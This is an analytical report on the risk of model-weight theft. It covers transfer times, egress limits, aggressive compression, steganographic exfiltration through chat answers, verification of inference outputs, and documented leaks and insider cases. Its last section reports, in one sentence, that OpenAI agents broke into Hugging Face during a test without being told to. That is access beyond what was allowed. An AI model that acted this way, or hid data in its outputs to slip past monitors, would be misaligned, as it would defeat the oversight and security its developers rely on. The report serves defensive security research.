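Nuclear weapons might be an unusual case, but *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) argues that military technology more broadly has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to bring its fighters up to the American standard, despite its cyber-espionage.

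Their explanation is that many things have to work together. In War on the Rocks they write that tiny imperfections can make a whole aircraft fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures. Their main example in The Washington Post is the jet engine, where a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre matters and whose materials and processes China had not mastered. A factory with a stolen drawing has the right dimension but still has to learn how to produce it consistently.

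They do allow, however, that a stolen detail about how to make one material could be decisive for a country that has done the first 90% of the work itself. Engineers on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. So espionage helps most when the thief is already close behind, as Bostrom's point about absorptive capacity suggests.

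The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) accepts the Gillis' account of why Soviet technology theft often failed, but argues that China is much better placed. Its companies are part of the supply chains of the firms they might copy, and its students and universities take part in research worldwide. Through these contacts China can acquire skills as well as documents, which weakens the barrier the Gillis describe. Part of their engine example is also out of date. In 2021 China publicly displayed its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese-made engines. The Gillis were right that copying is slow, since this took many years, but a state with enough money and patience was able to do it.

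The manufacturing problem largely disappears with software, because a perfect copy of a program has no new flaws and the thief needs no factory. The Gillis' argument would apply much better to someone who stole a laboratory's notes and tried to repeat a large training run, in which many small errors could spoil the result.

### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has publicly established who was in the group. It tried to auction the tools, attracted little money, and on 14 April 2017 published a large set of them for anyone to download. The set included EternalBlue, a program that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers over a network. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

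Criminals soon used the tools to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. On 12 May, 28 days after publication, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread by itself, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June, 74 days after publication, NotPetya used the same tool in an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

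Within 11 weeks, two states hostile to the United States had used an American cyberweapon in two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history. They needed no rare materials, and the weapon ran on ordinary computers. Both states already employed skilled hackers, but so do many other states, and ordinary criminals also used the weapon.

At least one group used versions of some NSA tools before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that hackers it called Buckeye, whom other researchers link to China, had been using them since March 2016, more than a year before the April release. Symantec's best guess was that Buckeye had reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack. Using software against an opponent can let the opponent copy it, which is rarely true of a bomb.

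The comparison with AI has limits. The Shadow Brokers published the tools, so thousands of people could study them and share what they learned, while a thief who keeps a stolen model secret gets no such help. EternalBlue was also tiny compared with a large model, and its users got one product of the NSA's work without the agency's ability to find new flaws. WannaCry was rather clumsily made. Within hours a researcher found a way to stop it spreading, and its makers collected very little ransom. Microsoft's patch protected any computer that installed it from EternalBlue, but the owner of a stolen AI model can't issue a patch that stops the model working for the thief.

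### What makes copying fast

Three differences help explain why hackers could use the leaked NSA tools within weeks, while the bomb programmes took years. The hackers received working tools, while Soviet engineers received a description of a bomb. Many people already had the skills to use the tools, and doing so required no scarce input comparable to plutonium.

It is hard to tell which of the three features matters most, because there is only one really fast case and the slow cases usually lacked all three. Livermore's early history gives some idea of how much delay missing experience causes by itself. Its designers had access to Los Alamos's written knowledge and to the American stock of nuclear material, yet their first two bombs failed embarrassingly in 1953, and they had no successful test until March 1955. Their choice of untried designs caused part of the delay, so a careful copier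 would probably lose less than two years. Britain had experienced people but had to produce its own plutonium, and took five years. These comparisons are crude, but they suggest that a scarce input can delay a copier at least as much as missing skills, and that a copier needs both the input and the skills to be fast.

Model weights have the first feature, as long as the thief wants to use the model as it is. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the policy institute RAND, argues this in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). He estimates that a thief would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and he considers the remaining obstacles minor. He thinks a theft could put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

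A thief who wants to improve the model needs skills that people learn largely by doing and can't get from files, such as deciding which experiments to run and noticing early that a large training run is going wrong. The thief would also need computing power. If the stolen model were a seed AI past the crossover point, computing power would be the main thing missing, as plutonium was for the Soviet Union while it waited for its reactor.

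## Calculations and experiments on how fast a model can be moved and run

A thief needs computing power only after getting the weights out, and how hard that is depends largely on the size of the file. The leading developers' models are secret, so a model of published size has to stand in for them. The French developer Mistral (2026) reports that its open-weight model Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. A secret model of the same size would take just as long to copy.

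### File size and transfer time

Two formulas give the time a copy takes:

$$\text{file size} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

$$\text{transfer time} = \frac{\text{file size}}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits for each parameter. They often round the parameters to 8 or even 4 bits to run the model more cheaply, usually with a small loss of quality. At 8 bits, Large 4 takes up about 1.05 terabytes (TB), or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would move it in 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours.

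| Bits per parameter | File size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 TB | 47 hours | 4.7 hours | 28 minutes |
| 8 | 1.05 TB | 23 hours | 2.3 hours | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 0.53 TB | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes |

Many homes have a connection of one gigabit per second, and large data centres have far more. These times assume that the thief has the whole connection and that nobody interferes.

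A portable drive is faster than most connections. The 8-bit file fits on a 2 TB solid-state drive the size of a matchbox, and copying it could take under 18 minutes at a write speed of one gigabyte per second. The 4-bit file would fit on a 1 TB memory card but would take longer to write.

Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights can leave a data centre only physically or through its internet connection. Guarding the connection would be enough only if the building were perfectly secure, which no building is. None of the network defences below would stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

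### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a data centre in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Stolen emails or passwords are tiny compared with a company's normal traffic, so a cap would not stop them. Model weights are so large that a cap might. If the hardware lets out only *L* terabytes a day, an attacker who controls every computer inside still needs at least

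$$T_{\min} = \frac{W}{L}$$

days to send out *W* terabytes of weights. The developer would not have to know how the attacker got in. It would only have to make sure that nobody could tamper with the cap, which is a much simpler device than the machines behind it. The security standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's five levels of protection for weights, also asks for a bandwidth cap built into the hardware.

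A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers, which use the same connection. Suppose a service produces 250 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word) and each takes four bytes as text. That is 1 TB a day, so the cap has to be at least that high, and an attacker who used all of it could remove the 8-bit copy of a model like Large 4 in about 25 hours. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 LessWrong post, similarly estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB, so a limit alone would delay theft by about a day.

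A commenter on that post estimated that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day and that the model's weights take up 1 to 10 TB. This is a rough extrapolation from Google's published token counts, and it assumes that a tenth of those tokens were output. But both estimates suggest that within days, a popular service sends out about as much data in text as its model's weights contain.

Greenblatt had expected a more favourable ratio for a developer's best model. By a common rule of thumb, training makes the best use of computing power with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 21 trillion tokens for a model of Large 4's size. He reasoned that if customers used far more tokens than that, the developer should have spent more on training a better model. If they used another 21 trillion over the model's lifetime, and a tenth of these were output, the service would send out a total of 8.4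 TB, only eight times the size of the weights. A service that produces 1 TB a day passes that total in nine days. His argument may still hold for an expensive model with few users, and he acknowledged that developers' cheaper models would have a much worse ratio.

An attacker could hardly use the whole connection without being noticed, however. Another commenter asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The reply was that they certainly would, and that the limit exists to give them time to notice, since without it the theft might be over before anyone could respond. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to use a small part of the traffic, which takes longer. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one reader imagined leaking 128 bytes in each user session. At a billion sessions a month, a 0.64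 TB model would take five months to leak.

Egress limits work much better for a system that only the developer uses. Suppose 1,000 researchers each take 100,000 tokens a day out of the data centre, about as much text as a long book. That comes to 0.4 gigabytes (GB) a day. At that rate, the 1.05 TB copy would take about seven years. AI agents working inside the company produce far more text. If 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic reported on one internal platform, each wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, they would produce about 0.5 TB a day. But most of that text is intermediate work that nobody outside the data centre needs to read. Greenblatt suggests putting the researchers' own computers beside the model, behind a further limit, so that their heavy use of the model does not pass through the outside connection. A developer with a seed AI might well keep it internal at first, which would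 make a strict limit practical.

An egress limit protects the model's weights but not smaller things, such as the training code or the ideas behind the model. Under a limit of 0.1 TB a day, a gigabyte of source code could leave in about 14 minutes, and an algorithmic insight in much less than a second. The LessWrong post gives a similar example, in which a company runs a public model with a private adapter, a small file that changes the model's behaviour. If a team of about 20 sends out 0.7 GB a day, an attacker sending data at the same rate could copy out a 10-megabyte adapter in 20 minutes.

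Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that such a scheme could fairly cheaply prevent any theft of weights that didn't involve breaking into the building. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that limits and compression would be a useful line of defence. He also wrote that he was not a security expert. To secure the building, he proposed thick walls, a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and staff working in groups of five who watch one another. An attacker who couldn't remove the weights might still secretly use the model where it was. He thought this would be considerably less bad than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems.

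### Shrinking the weights

A thief with a limited connection can copy a model faster by compressing it first. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs well straight away, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller the file could become.

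The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers compressed it to different sizes, repaired each version with a billion tokens of training, and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 56.5%. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the repaired model scored 54.9%, while a leading conventional method had fallen to the level of guessing. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the repair had not simply taught the model the answers.

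The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. If the result carried over to a model like Large 4, the file would shrink to about 0.15 TB, and a one-gigabit connection could move it in 20 minutes.

It may not carry over so well. The repaired model was noticeably worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, which the exam score doesn't show. On Qwen2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, the exam score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues repaired that model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen2-7B was harder to compress or just needed more repair.

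They also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a 160-fold reduction might be possible for Llama-3-70B. They based this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not run the recovered model, so the 160-fold figure is best treated as a conjecture.

To find out what compression would do for a thief, Brown and colleagues calculated the length of an attack on a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 TB at 16 bits. In their scenario the attacker already controls the server that runs the model but can't enter the building. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the attacker also controls, a technique called steganography. The time in days is

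$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

where *M* is the size of the model, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the data that each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts, and *s* the share of that data that can carry hidden content. They assumed up to 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of up to 10%, and 32-fold compression. With the upper values, the formula gives these times:

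| What the average user receives | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output affects how long a theft takes even more than compression does. A thief would need months to hide a compressed model in text but only minutes to hide it in video, because video contains far more data. Developers could keep the language model on separate machines from the image and video generators and tightly limit the data that passes between them.

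Compression by a factor of 32 leaves half a bit per parameter, which is further than the experiments went. At the closest setting, 0.58 bits, the small model's exam score fell to 48.4%, a loss of about a quarter of its margin over guessing. Such a copy might still be useful to a criminal, but perhaps not to a government that wanted to match the frontrunner.

A theft that takes *T* days has a *(1 − p)^T* chance of finishing unnoticed, where *p* is the chance of detection on any one day. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%. At that rate, a thief in the text-and-images case would succeed 89% of the time without compression, and so would hardly need it. If *p* were 5%, the uncompressed theft would almost always fail, while the compressed one would succeed about 83% of the time. Compression therefore helps a thief most against a developer that monitors its systems fairly well. The calculation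 leaves out the chance that compressing the weights on the developer's own machines would attract attention.

Brown and colleagues also tried defences that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together, was more promising but not secure. The team could easily undo the rearrangement of a single layer, though doing so for a whole model looked much harder.

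The most successful method tested was a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training. The tests didn't include anyone trying to remove it. Such a mark wouldn't prevent a theft, but it could help a developer that found a stolen model work out which data centre it came from.

### Checking answers for hidden data

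The developer can directly reduce *s*, the share of each answer that can carry hidden content. Karvonen's filter uses a language model to flag answers that look too improbable to be normal text. It would catch a thief who sent the weights as long strings of numbers, but a more careful thief could hide them in text that reads naturally.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter check. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program uses a random number to pick one. If the developer records how it generated the random numbers, a separate trusted computer can repeat the calculation and check whether an uncompromised server would have picked the same token. An attacker who changes tokens to carry hidden data will cause mismatches.

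Honest servers also produce a few mismatches, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were close enough calls for rounding to change the outcome. A thief can hide data only in these close calls. If each one offers two acceptable tokens, the average capacity is

$$0.02 \times \log_2 2 = 0.02 \text{ bits per token}$$

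Without a check, a token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 16.6 bits. In this simple model, the thief would therefore keep about 0.1% of the original capacity. The model holds only if the recipient of the hidden data doesn't know the random numbers.

The measured bound is looser but depends on fewer assumptions. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, their check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what could be hidden without it, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a 1 TB model that could otherwise be removed in a day would take more than 200 days, and the model might well be out of date by then.

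The paper gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. A service that checked 250 billion tokens a day would have up to 2.5 billion false alarms a day at the first rate and 25 million at the second. Staff could not review each alarm in either case, so the developer would have to look for patterns across users or machines.

Checking answers takes less computer time than producing them, because a computer can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once and the developer can check only a random sample. The scheme works only if the checking computer has not been compromised, nobody can alter the record of answers, and the attacker cannot predict which answers the developer will check. It also assumes that the attacker has no other way to send data out, such as signals hidden in the timing of messages. An attacker skilled enough to take over the main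 servers might be able to take over the checking computer too, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping it almost entirely disconnected.

They did not search for prompts that would produce unusually many close calls, though a determined attacker presumably would. The check only detects hidden data, so the developer would also have to withhold suspicious answers to stop the leak.

### Compressing legitimate text

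A developer can also set a lower limit if it compresses the answers it sends to customers. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the valuable model and an outer one serves customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inner centre sends only the information that the weaker model needs to reconstruct the answer, so predictable words require almost no data. He thought a 100-fold reduction was plausible but was very unsure.

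In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small open-weight model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size with no loss. Versions adapted to particular subjects, such as programming or fiction, compressed them to about 10%. This would allow a data limit ten times lower without changing any answer. However, the sender and receiver have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, so the rounding differences that complicate output checking could also garble a compressed message.

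Asking the model to rewrite its answers to competition mathematics problems more concisely reduced them to 3–4% of their original size. Customers would then receive a different text, which might be acceptable for a calculation but less so for an explanation or a story.

The title refers to a more extreme method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. Haiku, a small Claude model, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus, a much larger one, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. Only Opus's ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the protected data centre. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, the method recovered 23–72% of the gap on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones.

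But most of the improvement came from the questions. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of the gap on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23% with Opus's help. On competition problems it did better alone, recovering 11% against 7%. Opus could also see the correct answer in the main test, which it could not in ordinary use. Ten bits may one day be enough for some questions, but for now the tenfold lossless compression is more useful.

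This table combines the estimates for the model of 1.05 trillion parameters, with a service that produces 1 TB of text a day. The compressed copy uses 1.15 bits per parameter, on the generous assumption that the result for the small Qwen model carries over to this larger one.

| Protection | 8-bit copy, 1.05 TB | Compressed copy, 0.15 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 TB a day | 25 hours | 3.6 hours |
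| Limit of 0.1 TB a day, with answers compressed tenfold | 10.5 days | 1.5 days |
| Output checks that hold hidden data to 0.5% of the text | 210 days | 30 days |

The gains from the tighter limit and the output checks don't multiply. Compressing an honest answer doesn't remove data hidden in its choice of words, so a thief who has to get past the checks is already using less than the tighter limit allows. If the thief defeats the checks, the limit still applies. Together, the two measures could lengthen a theft from hours to weeks, which would give a developer that was watching for theft a reasonable chance of noticing.

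### What it takes to run the copy

Someone who has the weights still needs computers with enough memory to hold them. A common server for large models has eight Nvidia H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. The 8-bit copy of Large 4 leaves only 78 GB for everything else, including the data stored for each conversation, which grows with the length of the text. The server could barely run this copy. A thief with one server would probably use a 4-bit copy, which would leave about 600 GB free.

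Figures for the model's predecessor, Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, are consistent with this. Spheron, a company that rents out processors, estimates that Large 3's weights take up about 700 GB at 8 bits and lists a single server with eight H200s as a practical choice for running it. At 16 bits the weights would take up 1,350 GB, more than the server's 1,128 GB of GPU memory.

Memory and speed make different demands. Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each token, but it has to keep all of them available because the next token may need different ones. Someone with little money could take advantage of this by running the model slowly on a server without specialised processors. At 4 bits, the computer has to read about 26 GB of weights for each token:

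$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}} = \frac{400\ \text{GB/s}}{26\ \text{GB}} \approx 15$$

The 400 GB per second is an assumed figure for a powerful ordinary server. Fifteen tokens a second is faster than most people read, so even an amateur could use a stolen model of this size as a personal assistant.

A copy of a large laboratory's workforce would need far more. Anthropic's 30,000 agents run on models whose size is secret, but suppose that a thief wanted the same number with a model like Large 4. The number of servers is

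$$\text{servers} = \frac{\text{agents} \times \text{tokens per second for each agent}}{\text{tokens per second for each server}}$$

If each agent writes 50 tokens a second and a server with eight processors produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, the thief needs 300 servers, or 2,400 processors, to run 30,000 agents. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor per hour, this would cost about $63 million a year. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower, because agents spend some of their time waiting for other programs and some reading long documents. A large company or a government could afford any cost in that range. A criminal group probably could not, and would have trouble renting so many processors without attracting attention.

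### What it takes to improve the copy

Making small changes to a stolen model takes fairly little computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Training Large 4 on a billion tokens, the amount Brown and colleagues used for their repair, would therefore take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. One server with eight processors could perform these in about a day at typical efficiency, if it had enough memory.

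One such server would not have enough memory for ordinary training, which stores several extra numbers for each parameter. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter in all, or 17 TB for this model, which would fill 15 servers. A thief who only wanted to remove restrictions could train a small adapter, which takes much less memory. A well-funded company could do either.

Training a comparable model from the beginning takes a proper data centre. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reports that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. If the training text came to 20 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the same rule gives

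$$6 \times (5.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

With each processor performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, the final run would take about 19 days. The experiments before it could take much longer. A run 100 times as large, closer to what the leading laboratories might attempt, would take the same 3,800 processors more than five years.

Running a stolen seed AI and training its successor would compete for the same processors. Mistral's 3,800 processors would be enough to run the 30,000 agents in the earlier example, but would leave only about 1,400 for their experiments. The agents might find more efficient methods, but testing them would also take computing power, especially at large scale.

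Estimates of each country's computing power are rough. The 3,800 processors are less than 0.1% of the more than five million that OpenAI's paper on international security attributes to the United States. In spring 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its worldwide list of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, but the list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total. If the five-to-one ratio still held, China would have the equivalent of about a million processors. That would be plenty to run a stolen model on a large scale and train successors to it, though a thief there would have far less hardware for improving the system than an American frontrunner would.

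## Known thefts, leaks and unauthorised access

Copying a leading model's weights might take only hours, but few thefts of weights have come to light, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from about 1 October 2026. It reports on letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and asked how they defend against such attempts. He warned that a theft of weights by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none of them seems to have published a reply since. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of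 distillation, in which Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of American ones, but distillation does not require stealing weights.

### Why so few cases are public

A company can report a theft only if it notices one, which is harder when the thief copies a file and leaves the original in place. A company that notices still has reason to keep quiet, because the news could worry customers and investors. A government that learned of a theft through its own spies might also say nothing, to protect its source.

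The law seldom requires anyone to tell the public about these incidents. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned when the incidents below happened. California requires large developers to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how little the silence is worth. Let *p* be the probability someone would have given, before looking at the record, that a foreign state has already stolen a leading model. Let *q* be the chance that the public would have heard about it. After hearing nothing, the probability should be

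$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If the initial estimate of the chance that a theft has happened is 30%, and a theft would have a 20% chance of becoming public, the absence of public reports lowers the estimate only to about 26%. If a theft would have an 80% chance of becoming public, the estimate falls to about 8%. These numbers are illustrative, but the absence of reports is reassuring only if most thefts become public, and the known cases give little reason to think they do.

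### Weights shared with outsiders

The two best-established leaks of model weights both began when a developer gave the files to people outside the company. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers for non-commercial work. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download all four models, which totalled about 235 GB. The largest had 65 billion parameters. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

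The LLaMA leak was public from the start, so Meta didn't have to detect it. The company sent takedown requests, but too many people already had copies, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. The files were certainly genuine, since approved researchers could compare them with their own. It is less clear how much harm the leak did. LLaMA was well behind the best models of its time, and in July 2023 Meta released its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak therefore brought wide access forward by only a few months.

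Mistral had a smaller leak in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Other users noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's own. Within about three days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The company had little reason to invent this, so his account of the source is fairly reliable. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2. Mensch said that it carried a watermark, a hidden mark similar in purpose to the one Brown and colleagues later tested. The leak seems to have done Mistral little damage.

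In both cases the leaker already had the file, or got it from someone who did, so an egress limit on the developer's own data centre would not have stopped the leak. Developers could avoid this kind of leak by keeping a seed AI's weights only on machines they control, but that would be hard for a company that rents its computers from a cloud provider.

### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took information about the computers that train and run models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists documents on Google's specialised AI chips, on the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and on a custom network card. Prosecutors did not accuse him of stealing model weights. The documents would have been most useful to someone who wanted to build a large data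 centre, but they would still have needed to make or buy the chips.

Prosecutors alleged in the 2024 indictment that Ding uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later put the total at over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, including 2,425 pages that they said contained trade secrets, The Wire China reports. Also in May 2022, Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him a job as chief technology officer.

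Google did not notice the uploads until December 2023, more than 18 months after the first one, and its security staff then found only 66 files. When an investigator contacted Ding, who was in China, he said he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, apparently after signing the statement.

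He gave himself away by presenting his new company to investors in Beijing on 24 November, with a slide that promised to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports that Google learned of the presentation three days after he resigned. The Wire China says the information came from someone outside Google, who has not been publicly identified. Google suspended his access about an hour after learning of it. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

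Google had monitoring software, and at the trial its staff explained why it had failed. Ding copied material in a way that removed the labels the software looked for. The software also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so flagging just one in 10,000 as suspicious would have given staff 600 alerts to check every day. Google also missed the simpler clue that Ding's laptop was connecting from China while an intern was scanning Ding's badge at the office in California.

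It is doubtful that the theft helped anyone. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the documents to anybody, or even opened them after uploading them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer telling the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them." An expert witness for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could use the documents to replicate any part of Google's system. A defence witness may have been partial, but some Chinese companies had similar doubts about what Ding had to offer. One investment firm turned down his project with Rongshu because the pitch did not explain the technical details well enough. Another company worried that Google's engineers might struggle elsewhere because its in-house systems were so specialised. These doubts fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument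 about tacit knowledge, though a large laboratory with its own chip designers might have learned more from the files than a start-up with three staff.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less a day. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), about 13 months of the salary Rongshu had offered him. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*,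 2026). He is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

In his August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". But at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The first description is more worrying for AI developers, because if a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for 18 months at a company with Google's resources, a careful one could presumably avoid detection for longer.

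The other insider case is still only an accusation. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Investigators think it had been there for about two days. The authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who they say had no permission to enter the room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government was involved.

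Whatever the court decides, someone could steal algorithmic insights by recording conversations, without access to a computer network. Researchers and executives have to discuss their most valuable ideas somewhere, and none of the technical defences that protect weights would protect what they say.

### Break-ins from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging service, and took details about GPT-4, the company's leading model that year. OpenAI said the hacker reached only the channels open to the whole company, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The breach is well established, but OpenAI has not published a list of what the hacker read or said how long the intrusion went unnoticed.

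OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. It reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The public found out when The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, at least 15 months after OpenAI detected it.

The breach also caused alarm inside OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, had written a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the breach he shared it with some of the board. A hacker who reads only messages can't run the model, but a rival laboratory might learn a good deal from those messages.

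In July 2026, according to The Indian Express, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says that the repository doesn't contain model weights or all of its code, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

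In late October a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described a less serious breach, saying the data included some business contacts and basic user records. Cathedral has a reason to exaggerate the break-in and Anthropic has a reason to play it down, so neither account settles how much Cathedral saw. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #192* that the team got in through weaknesses in other companies' products. He adds that recent hacks have done little damage so far because security testers carried out most of the important ones.

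The closest known case to hackers stealing weights was at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) describes two intrusions in October. In the first, attackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. In the second, they broke into an outside cloud provider that houses Fireworks' servers and accessed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. It isn't clear whether they copied any usable weights, or whether the customers' unfinished models were worth much. UNN's account relays a Bloomberg report and rests partly on unnamed sources.

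In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No thief had instructed them to, so a developer that only looks for suspicious people could miss a theft by its own system.

### Using a model without taking it

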